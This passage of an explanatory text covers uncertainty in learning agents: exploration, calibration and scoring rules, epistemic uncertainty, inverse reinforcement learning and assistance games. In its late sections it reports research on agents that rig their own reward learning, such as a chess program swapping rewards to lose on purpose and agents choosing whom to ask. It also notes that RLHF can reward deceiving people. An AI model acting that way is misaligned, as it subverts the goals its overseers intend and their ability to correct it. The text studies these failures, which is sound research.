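With optimism of this kind, the agent checks anything that might be excellent, however unlikely that is. Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, accounts for these probabilities by using the whole posterior. The agent draws one guess at random from its posterior, acts as if the guess were true, updates the posterior on the result, and draws again.

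Suppose one slot machine is known to pay half the time, and another has failed to pay on its only trial. If an agent began by treating every payout rate for the second machine as equally likely, its posterior after the failure is a Beta(1,2) distribution, with an average of one third. A greedy agent, which always picks the option with the highest average, will never play the second machine again. If that machine really pays 90% of the time, one agent in ten will see it fail on the first trial and give up the better machine. The mistake is permanent because a greedy agent collects evidence only about the machine it plays.

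Under Beta(1,2), the probability that the payout rate is above one half is 0.5², or 25%, so an agent using Thompson sampling returns to the second machine on the next play with that probability. If the machine fails again, the probability falls to 12.5%, and after ten failures in a row it is about 0.05%. If the machine pays on the second trial instead, the probability rises to 50%. The agent's doubt about the machine determines how often it tries it, so the trials stop without further instruction as the doubt goes away.

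Thompson sampling is only a substitute for calculating the value of information. On the last play of the game, the agent can't use anything it learns, so the greedy choice, the machine with the better average, is correct. Thompson sampling would still choose the other machine a quarter of the time.

### The price of never guessing

A KWIK learner has to be right every time it answers, which can force it to say "I don't know" a huge number of times. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, give an example equivalent to finding the one code that opens a safe. Suppose the code has 20 binary digits, and the learner must say whether each code it sees is the right one. A learner that always says "no" makes one mistake, and then knows the code. A learner that may not make a mistake can't rule out any code it hasn't seen, so it might say "I don't know"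 1,048,575 times.

The same problem arises with conjunctions, which are rules that require several conditions at once, such as "the alarm sounds if the door is open and the lights are off". A learner that guesses "false" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes while learning a conjunction of n yes-or-no variables. Each mistake shows it a case where the rule was true, so it can discard every condition that was not met. According to Li and colleagues, a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) "I don't know" answers. For 40 variables that is roughly a million, compared with at most 41 mistakes for the guessing learner. The KWIK learner may need so many because it learns mostly from cases where the rule is false, which show that some condition failed but not which one.

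Allowing even one mistake greatly reduces how often a learner must say "I don't know". Suppose there are a million hypotheses. Sayedi and colleagues' learner predicts the majority answer if fewer than 1,000 hypotheses disagree with it, and otherwise says "I don't know". Each "I don't know" removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, so there can be at most 1,000 of them before the first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses, and the enumeration algorithm can then take over, saying "I don't know" fewer than 1,000 more times. The total is at most 2,000, and adjusting the threshold along the way lowers it to about 1,400.

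| Mistakes allowed | "I don't know" answers needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 1,400 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | about 126 |
| 20 | 0 |

Sayedi and colleagues also show that a learner can do better by sometimes saying "I don't know" instead of always guessing. For example, a doctor wants to find out which of 30 foods cause a patient's allergic reactions, where any one of the culprits is enough to cause a reaction. A doctor who always guesses may make 30 mistakes. The doctor can instead say "I don't know" when a meal contains exactly one untested food and no known culprit, and predict a reaction when it contains two or more untested foods. After each "I don't know", the patient's response shows whether the one untested food is a culprit. If the doctor wrongly predicts a reaction, all the untested foods in the meal are cleared, and there are at least two of them. The doctor therefore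 makes at most 15 mistakes, and at most 30 mistakes and "I don't know"s combined. If admitting ignorance is less harmful than being wrong, this is strictly better than always guessing in the worst case.

How much a learner should guess therefore depends on how much worse a mistake is than an "I don't know". *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as the special case in which the penalty for a mistake is infinite and the penalty for an "I don't know" is finite. When both penalties are finite, a learner also needs to know how probable the dissenting hypotheses are. In the safe example, a KWIK learner says "I don't know" to the first code, although all but one of the 1,048,576 hypotheses predict "no". A learner with probabilities could see that "no" is almost certainly right, and would guess it unless a mistake were about a million times worse than an "I don't know".

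Abstaining is only one use for such a signal. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) surveys programs that pass a hard case to another model or a human expert, or that give an answer and report how uncertain it is.

### Is random exploration a counterexample?

A much simpler way to explore is to pick a random option on, say, 10% of plays and the option with the best average on the rest. This requires only point estimates, so a learner can discover things without representing what it does not know. It will eventually return to the slot machine that failed once and, if that machine is the better one, find that out.

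A program that explores at random cannot choose what to discover, so it wastes trials. With two machines, a program that plays at random 10% of the time tries the second one on at least 5% of its plays, however much evidence it already has. If that machine pays only 10% of the time and the first pays 50%, the program gives up about 200 wins over 10,000 plays. Thompson sampling would have made these plays rare early on. An engineer can reduce the waste by making random plays less frequent over time, but this relies on the engineer's assumptions, as a schedule of step sizes does.

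A learner that doesn't track what it has yet to try wastes far more choices when a discovery takes several right steps in a row. For example, a corridor might have 20 rooms with two doors in each. One door leads to the next room, the other leads back to the start, and the only reward is at the far end. A program that picks doors at random needs 20 correct choices in a row, which takes 2,097,150 choices on average. A program that remembers where each door led, and heads for the nearest one it has not tried, needs at most 230, because it opens no more than one wrong door per room and walks back each time. A 21st room would roughly double the first figure and add only 22 to the second.

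This corridor is close to the worst case for random exploration. Random choice is much easier to program, and it may be good enough when smaller rewards along the way guide the learner or when the learner can easily run many trials in a simulation.

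## What calibration measures and what it misses

An agent that is 90% sure of a bet that wins half the time will refuse to pay for information it needs. One lost bet does not reveal this overconfidence, because a 90% forecast allows for some losses. An observer has to compare many forecasts with their outcomes to detect it.

The usual tool, a reliability diagram, groups forecasts by stated probability and plots how often the event occurred in each group. If the forecaster is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by group size. Suppose a program answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 90%, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 60%, and 26 (65%) are right. Its expected calibration error is 0.6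 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The result depends on how the observer groups the answers. Suppose one group covers confidences from 80% to 100%. Half of its answers have 82% confidence and are right 92% of the time, and the other half have 92% confidence and are right 82% of the time. Confidence and accuracy both average 87%, so the measured gap is zero, although every forecast is off by ten points.

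### Scores that reward honesty

Two other measures score each forecast separately. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. If it rains, a 70% forecast of rain gets a Brier score of 0.09 and a logarithmic score of 0.36. If it stays dry, the scores are 0.49 and 1.20.

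Statisticians call both of these proper scoring rules, because a forecaster who wants the best expected score should state exactly what they believe. For the Brier score, suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is p but reports q. The expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The reported probability q affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals the believed probability p. Lower scores are better, and with a belief of 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, while a claim of certainty has 0.30. Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome would reward exaggeration, because the honest report would have an expected score of 0.42 and the claim of certainty 0.30.

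The two proper scores differ most at extreme probabilities. The logarithmic score is infinite when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens, so it enforces Cromwell's rule, while the Brier score never exceeds 1. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that the logarithmic score can put too much weight on very small probabilities and that the Brier score barely responds to them.

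### Calibration without knowledge

If it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who says 70% every day is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A second forecaster says 90% on half the days and 50% on the others, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score, 0.17.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) explains the difference by splitting the Brier score into two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days that received it. The refinement part measures how mixed the weather was among days with the same forecast. Both forecasters score zero on calibration, but the second has a lower refinement score because its forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones better.

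Sorting matters for decisions. In the garage example, throwing out a box is worthwhile only if the probability of rubbish is above 80%. A robot that gives every box 70% leaves them all and gains nothing. If it could tell the 90% boxes from the 50% boxes, it would throw out the 90% boxes and gain an average of 5 on each, or 2.5 per box overall.

A badly calibrated forecaster can be more useful than a calibrated one. Foster and Hart give the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 75% before each rainy day and 25% before each dry one is badly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.0625, while one who always says 50% is calibrated and scores 0.25. The first forecaster's error is also easy to correct. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that received the same forecast eventually removes the calibration part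 of the score, whatever the weather does. This doesn't improve the score of the forecaster who always says 50%.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated the same problem for programs that answer questions. Each question had a difficulty and ten possible answers, some right and some wrong. A confidence score that depended only on the difficulty had an expected calibration error of just 0.01, even though it gave right and wrong answers to the same question equal confidence.

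### What a Bayesian must expect, and what anyone can achieve

Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a Bayesian forecaster who learns each day's weather before making the next forecast must expect to be perfectly calibrated in the long run. Each day's surprise is the outcome minus the forecast, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. After a forecast of 30%, the surprise is 0.7 if it rains and −0.3 if it doesn't. The average surprise under the forecaster's own probabilities is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. This is true every day, whatever happened before, so surprises behave like winnings from a series of fair bets and tend to cancel out. After 10,000 days, the forecaster expects the average surprise to be within about 0.005 of zero.

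The argument works for any selection of days, as long as the observer selects each day before knowing its weather. This allows stricter tests than an ordinary reliability diagram. If digits strictly alternate between zero and one, the scientist who gives each digit about a 50% chance of being a one looks well calibrated overall. But if an observer checks only the digits that follow a one, the forecasts still average about 50%, while none of those digits is a one.

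Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) point out in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that learning the outcomes is essential. Suppose an agent must forecast every toss of the coin from the crooked workshop without seeing any results. It forecasts 50% each time, yet it is sure that the frequency of heads will be close to 80% or 20%, so it expects to be miscalibrated but doesn't know in which direction.

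Dawid saw his theorem as a problem for Bayesian theory. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that they think the next day has a 50% chance of exceeding, and that for years the actual temperature is higher on 80% of days. By the forecaster's own probabilities, each of those days was an independent toss of a fair coin, so they must still give tomorrow a 50% chance of being hotter than the temperature they name. The forecaster gives zero probability to being miscalibrated forever, which conflicts with Cromwell's rule.

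Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that every prior is miscalibrated for some possible weather. For example, the true chance of rain could be 50 points higher than the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and 100% minus the forecast when it is above 50%. It would then rain on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast.

Dawid advises people to treat their own probabilities like the output of a diagnostic program and to correct or replace them if their record is bad, even though Bayesian theory does not permit this. Joseph Kadane objected in a printed reply that the theorem is about an infinitely long run, so no finite record can contradict it. He also thought no one could meet the theory's requirement to state in advance how they would respond to every future discovery.

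Oakes's weather depends on knowing what the forecast will be. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who picks forecasts partly at random can be calibrated whatever the weather does. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof:

1. Treat forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who sees all past forecasts and chooses the weather to spoil the forecaster's calibration, but who cannot see today's random draw.
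2. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, it could announce the true chance of rain each day, rounded to a multiple of 10%, say. Over enough days it would be calibrated to within the rounding and a small sampling error.
3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem covers finite games between two players who may choose at random. It implies that if the forecaster has a good enough reply to every strategy of the rainmaker, then it has a single strategy that is good enough against all of them.

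That single strategy uses only the record of past forecasts and weather. It guarantees an expected calibration error of at most 10% after 1,000 days, and at most 1% after a million. According to Hart, several journals rejected the paper because they thought the result could not be true.

A good calibration record is therefore no evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the weather. The Brier score is a better test because it also rewards sorting rainy days from dry ones. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) shows that payments based on predictions can distinguish real experts from impostors when expertise is the ability to find things out.

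### Predicting two outcomes at once

The Brier score of a single forecast does not show whether more evidence would improve the forecast. Suppose an agent has a coin it knows is fair and a coin from the street, and considers every possible bias of the street coin equally likely. It forecasts a 50% chance of heads on the next toss of either coin, and scores 0.25 however the toss lands. But its forecasts for two heads in a row differ. For the fair coin, the probability is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. For the street coin, a first head raises the probability of a second to 2/3, so the probability of two heads is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

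The difference of 1/12 measures the agent's ignorance. If p is the street coin's true probability of heads, the probability of two heads is the average of p² over the agent's beliefs. Subtracting the square of the average of p leaves the variance of those beliefs, which is 1/12. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) defines ignorance as the loss a learner could expect to avoid by finding out the true probabilities. Under the Brier score, that loss is also 1/12, because knowing the street coin's bias would lower the expected score from 1/4 to 1/6.

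Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, apply this idea to networks that label images. In their example, a network gives "rabbit" and "duck" 50% each for an ambiguous drawing. People may be divided over the label, or the network may not have learned what they would say. The paper proves that a network can make nearly perfect single forecasts and still support decisions no better than random guesses, while nearly perfect joint forecasts always support nearly optimal decisions. For example, the single forecasts are the same for the fair coin and the street coin, but a bet that two tosses will match has a 1/2 chance of winning with the fair coin and a 2/3 chance with the street coin.

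Engineers often get joint forecasts from an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where the data settle the answer and to disagree elsewhere, so disagreement serves as a sign of ignorance. If every network gives "rabbit" 50%, the ensemble treats the label as random, and the probability that two people will both say "rabbit" is 25%. If half the networks give 90% and half give 10%, the average is still 50%, but that probability rises to (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 41%. Researchers also use ensembles of reward models for agents that learn their goals from people.

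Training many large networks takes a lot of computation, so Osband and colleagues attach a small network, the epinet, to a single large one. The epinet takes random numbers as an extra input, and its output varies with them much as answers vary between the members of an ensemble. A fixed, untrained part of the epinet creates this variation, and training cancels it where there is enough data. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, a network with an epinet made better joint forecasts than an ensemble of 100 networks, although it was smaller than two of those networks combined. Adding the epinet hardly changed the single forecasts. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) uses networks of this kind to search for new molecules.

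Disagreement can miss errors that all the networks share. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, therefore train a network on pairs of independent answers to the same question, such as labels that two people gave to the same image. The network forecasts the first answer, then sees it and forecasts the second. If the network already knows how often people give each label, the first answer tells it nothing new. Any change in its forecast is therefore a sign of ignorance:

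ignorance about answer y = P(y) × [P(y again, after seeing y) − P(y)]

This quantity is 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12 for heads on the street coin and 0 for the fair coin. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the forecasts of pairs are calibrated, it equals the average squared gap between the network's single forecasts and the true probabilities.

The experiments tested several methods on small photographs, each labeled by more than 50 people. A harder version added extra classes and scrambled the middle of each image. The table compares each method's estimate of its squared error with the actual figure.

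| Method | Original task: estimated | Original task: actual | Harder task: estimated | Harder task: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Forecasting pairs (better of two versions) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's disagreement was the same on both tasks, although its actual error was almost three times as large on the harder one. Its ordinary calibration error was 0.03 on both, so neither measure reflected the difference in actual error.

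Forecasting pairs requires two independent answers to each question, such as two people's labels for the same photograph. A second answer is often unavailable, as with tomorrow's weather, which happens only once. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a network trained to predict pairs from only one real outcome per question can estimate its total uncertainty but can't separate ignorance from chance.

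### Why training cannot simply reward an honest report of ignorance

A more direct approach is to have a network output a distribution over possible probabilities and to score that distribution against what happens. But Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, found that common scores of this kind reward false certainty.

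Suppose an agent has to report its beliefs about an untossed coin from the crooked workshop. One common method scores the report by averaging the Brier scores of the possibilities in it. If the agent honestly gives equal probability to 80% and 20% heads, it scores (0.04 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.34 however the toss lands. If it claims to be certain that the coin is fair, it gets a better (lower) score of 0.25, even though it knows the claim is false. For the same reason, a network trained on coin tosses with this score will report complete certainty about the observed frequency, whether it has seen ten tosses or ten million.

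No other score for single tosses fully solves the problem, because a report's expected score depends only on how likely the next toss is to land heads, which is 50% for both the fair coin and the workshop coin. Each report therefore has the same expected score for both coins, so no score can make "fair" strictly the best report for one and "unknown" strictly the best for the other. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) proved more general results of this kind for categorical and numerical outcomes, under certain conditions on the loss.

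They conclude that representing ignorance requires a prior, and that the choice of prior affects how much ignorance a learner reports. This is true of the epinet, which trains on single labels but has a fixed part, chosen by its designers, that creates the initial variation. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) argues that current estimates also leave out bias, which can make a model's forecasts far from the truth even when their spread is small. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proves that spread cannot capture bias in a model whose stated ignorance is calibrated, but argues that users can still trust such a model locally.

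### When the inputs change

A model that is well calibrated on one kind of input may be poorly calibrated on another. Ovadia and colleagues distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling, a popular remedy for poor calibration, adjusts a single number after training to make a network's probabilities more or less extreme. Networks adjusted this way were well calibrated on the original photographs, but their calibration error rose sharply with stronger distortion.

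Ensembles of ten networks performed best under strong distortion, and five networks provided most of the benefit. In another test, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them images of letters, and most methods still produced confident predictions.

A confidence estimate can also change too little when the answer changes. In 2026 Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating the confidence of language models. Most gave steady estimates when the researchers reworded the prompt, but the estimates also differed little between answers with different meanings.

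### What learning and deference require

An agent that detects its own ignorance still has to decide how to respond. The Decoder reports on work by Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained agents to respond differently to risk, where the odds are known, and ambiguity, where they are not. To train an agent for ambiguity, they gave it advice from several other agents, which tended to disagree in unfamiliar situations, and it learned how to act on their disagreement. An agent that sought ambiguity collected more marbles of an unknown kind than its competitor, and ended up with more harmful marbles but also more valuable ones.

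Johnson and colleagues instead used ignorance as a reason for caution. Their network learned to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts who always knew which patch was unsafe. When the network could not see the patch, its forecasts of pairs of expert paths showed that it did not know where the patch was. A filter based on these forecasts rejected the risky shortcuts in favour of safe paths.

To learn, a system most needs to tell ignorance from chance, because another toss is worthwhile only when there is something left to learn. Poor calibration does less lasting damage to a learner that keeps seeing outcomes, because the learner can correct its forecasts as Foster and Hart describe.

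An agent deciding whether to defer may not see any outcomes until the harm is done, so its probabilities need to be right for the case at hand. When the garage robot is about to throw out a box, asking the owner is worth 40 times the probability that she wants the papers. If that probability is really 10%, asking is worth 4. A robot that estimates 1% calculates a gain of only 0.4, and won't ask if interrupting her carries a penalty of 1. The robot also needs to distinguish the boxes she is likely to want from the ones she isn't. If she wants 70% of the boxes and the robot gives every box 70%, it is calibrated, but it has to ask about all of them or none.

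Distinguishing ignorance from chance also matters for deference, because the owner can help only with what she knows. She can tell the robot whether she wants the papers, but can't predict a fair coin toss any better than it can. So the robot also needs some idea of what she knows and how reliably her words and actions reveal it.

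## Learning a goal from human behaviour

The garage owner's words and actions are evidence about what she wants, but the standard theory of reinforcement learning doesn't use such evidence. In this theory, the agent starts with a reward function and has to work out how to maximise it. A designer who isn't sure which reward function is right can take a shortcut and give the agent the average of the candidates.

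The shortcut works for the box of papers. At a 70% probability of rubbish, throwing it out has an expected utility of −5, so a robot whose reward function simply gave −5 for doing so would act in the same way. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this also holds for long series of actions. The expected total reward of a plan is a sum over situations:

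total = Σ (how often the plan leads to the situation) × (reward in that situation)

If nothing the agent observes depends on the true reward function, a given plan leads to each situation with the same frequency whichever candidate reward function is true. Averaging the plan's total reward across the candidates then gives the same result as averaging the reward functions first and computing the total from that average. The best plan for the average reward function is therefore also the best plan under the whole distribution.

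That condition fails as soon as the robot can ask the owner. A robot that considers both possibilities expects a reward of 7 from asking, because it will throw out the box only if she says it is rubbish. A robot whose reward for throwing out the box is fixed at the average, −5, would leave the box whatever she said, so it expects a reward of 0 from asking.

### Inferring a goal from one choice

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from behaviour. The behaviour rarely settles the matter. In an example from Ramachandran and Amir, an agent moves among four situations, and at least three kinds of reward function would explain what it does. They therefore compute a probability for each candidate:

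1. Start with a prior over reward functions.
2. For each candidate, work out the value of every option the person had, including its later consequences.
3. Calculate how likely the person was to make the observed choice if that candidate were true.
4. Multiply by the prior and divide by the total, as Bayes's rule requires.

The third step needs a model of the person. The usual one is noisily rational, which means that people choose better options more often than worse ones, and make fewer errors when more is at stake:

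P(choice | reward function) = exp(value of the choice / β) / Σ exp(value of each option / β)

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When β is close to 0, the person almost always picks the best option, and when β is very large, the person picks at random.

Suppose the garage roof starts dripping on the box while the owner is there. She can move the box or leave it. Leaving it has a value of 0. Moving it has a value of 3 if she wants the papers and −1 if they are rubbish, because moving it takes effort. She leaves it. Before seeing her choice, the robot assigned a 70% probability to the papers being rubbish.

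| | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance she leaves it if she wants the papers | 0.25% | 35% |
| Chance she leaves it if they are rubbish | 88% | 55% |
| Robot's new probability of rubbish | 99.9% | 78% |

Throwing out the box is worthwhile if the probability is above 80%, so the robot with the low β throws it out and the other leaves it. If the owner didn't notice the drip, her choice is no evidence about the papers, and the right probability is still 70%. The robot with the low β is nearly certain only because it overestimated her.

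A high β only delays the mistake. If she leaves the box under the drip a second time, the robot with β = 5 reaches 85% and throws it out too. The formula treats each choice as independent evidence, but if she still hasn't noticed the drip, the second choice provides no new evidence.

People can also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) that the noisily rational model can fail in this case. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish may be finding out whether they like it, but a robot using this model would infer that they already do.

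Even with a good model of the person, the posterior over reward functions is hard to compute, because each candidate requires solving a separate planning problem. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates this posterior. The method can also use the remaining uncertainty to choose the starting situation for the expert's next demonstration.

### The human as a second player

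So far the robot has only watched the human. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a two-player game between a human and a robot. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. The human knows θ, while the robot has only a prior over it. The robot tries to satisfy the human's desires without adopting them as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get her coffee but doesn't come to want coffee itself.

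Researchers now call these assistance games. They need no separate rules for asking and teaching, because both players do better if the robot learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the players can act optimally using only the current state and the robot's posterior, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at that posterior.

In their main example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot at first considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. If it had to act without watching, it would make 50 of each, worth 50 in total. Suppose instead that it watches the human make two of whichever item she prefers. If she makes staples, θ must be below 0.5 and averages 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples and expects a total value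 of 67.5.

She can do better still by using her choice to teach the robot her preferences. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, and both players understand this to mean that she hardly minds which items she gets, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). A robot that assumed she was only maximising the value of her own two items would misinterpret her choice.

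Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a demonstrator steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstration designed to teach also passed through other good areas, and the robot did significantly better. It did best when it assumed the demonstrator had an intermediate level of rationality. A robot that assumes the demonstrator acts randomly learns nothing, while one that assumes perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share a best path.

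The theory assumes that the two players can agree on a strategy in advance, which the paper calls infeasible in practice. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) adds that the players could solve such a game by having the human transmit θ at the start, after which ordinary reinforcement learning would be enough. Nobody knows how to write down θ for most things people want, so the game leaves out much of the difficulty. Solving the game also took a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced this by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using the fact that the human knows θ. Their method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational.

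### A written goal is evidence too

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the reward function an engineer writes is only one more piece of evidence about what the engineer wants, so writing it down does not remove the uncertainty. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass, and it never occurs to her that the robot might meet lava.

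Their model assumes that Alice chose a function that works well on the maps she had in mind:

P(written function | true function) ∝ exp(value / β)

The value is the true reward a robot would earn on those maps by following the written function. (The paper multiplies by its β instead of dividing, so a larger β there means a more reliable designer.) Since the maps contain no lava, the written function would have worked equally well whether Alice hates lava, likes it or doesn't care. So the robot can learn a lot about grass from her choice, but nothing about lava.

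The robot must also use this uncertainty when it chooses what to do. Suppose a shortcut across lava saves travel time worth 2 points, and the true score for crossing lava is equally likely to be −20, 0 or 20. The average score for crossing is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut, as it would if it took the written function literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot judge each step by the worst reward function in a sample from its posterior. In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than a literal one, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a program first sorted each patch of ground into dirt, grass or target. The program could classify lava as the target, which misled the literal robot, and the sorting also made it harder to infer which reward functions fitted Alice's choice.

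The worst-case rule makes the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold as firmly as lava, a drawback the paper acknowledges. Asking Alice avoids this problem. If she can tell the robot the true score, its expected reward is (0 + 2 + 22) / 3 = 8, compared with 2 for taking the shortcut at once. A robot that maximises expected reward would therefore give up as much as 6 points of reward to get her answer. The worst-case rule is most useful when nobody is there to ask. It also requires the robot's hypotheses to include the true reward function or something close to it.

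### When the agent can influence what it learns

An agent that learns its goal while acting on it may be able to influence what it learns. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe a child who is choosing between becoming a banker and a doctor, and who will follow the advice of the first parent they ask. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor earns 1. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function, given the agent's whole history of actions and observations.

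The process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the expected result. More exactly, the average of the reward functions, weighted by their final probabilities, must have the same expected value whatever the agent does.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine how probable each reward function is, and the agent's actions only reveal those facts:

P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | world) × P(world | history)

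Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't always hold. What the child believes about the parents decides the matter:

| What the child believes | Type of process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable, but the child can influence it |
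| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable |

In the second case, the child expects the same mix of answers from either parent. But if the parents disagree, no fact about the world determines which career is right until the child picks whom to ask. In the third case, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask.

Riggable learning can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1. Asking the father is then better for both a future banker and a future doctor, but the child still asks the mother, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. Unriggable processes rule out this kind of sacrifice, but they can still give an agent a reason to manipulate its rewards. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that a coin toss assigns to play white or black, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, the program can swap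 the two rewards. Each reward function remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the program will make the swap because it would then be rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is easier than winning.

They also trained simple agents on a small grid where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would say doctor, the agent avoided them. Until it asked, its reward function stayed half banker and half doctor, so it went straight for the banker's money and scored 4.9 by that mixed function. It scored −0.1 by the doctor's reward function, which it could predict it would have received if it had asked. When the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the agent went to ask the mother, though it could already predict her answer, and ended with 9.5 instead of 9.9.

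A consistent Bayesian agent has no incentive to ask leading questions if it treats the human's wishes as a fixed fact and plans with the same model it learns from. If the garage robot knows that a leading question makes the owner say "rubbish", it will give that answer less weight, and it can't expect to become more confident by asking it. The danger arises when the planning part of a system can predict how a leading question will affect the answer, but the learning part ignores that effect.

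Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy. An agent told to follow the instructions that someone will put in an envelope in an hour can write those instructions itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it must instead follow the instructions that people would have written had they never switched it on. The remedy is hard to combine with correction, because a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance.

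### An assistant that doesn't know the plan

Developers train most chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that this discourages clarifying questions, because it rewards single replies that look good immediately. It can also reward deception, because people sometimes prefer answers that have fooled them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person really wants, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling them.

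Earlier assistance games had at most about 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the style of the video game Minecraft that has more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change. A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points.

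AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates the probability of each block type at every position in the grid and predicts the person's next action. A search program then uses these predictions to compare possible moves. The assistant can therefore dig foundations while it knows little about the house, and leave the decorations until it knows more.

Training the network also required simulated people. Two simulated builders that tried to maximise reward, one of them roughly noisily rational, were poor models of real players. After five minutes, the noisily rational one had finished 96% of a house, while real people had finished 42%. Its average logarithmic score for predicting people's actions was 12.2, against 1.9 for a program that imitated recorded players (lower is better). Methods that infer goals from the exponential formula alone may therefore misinterpret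 real people's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues got the best assistants by combining imitation with planning.

With the chosen simulated builder, the results were:

| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
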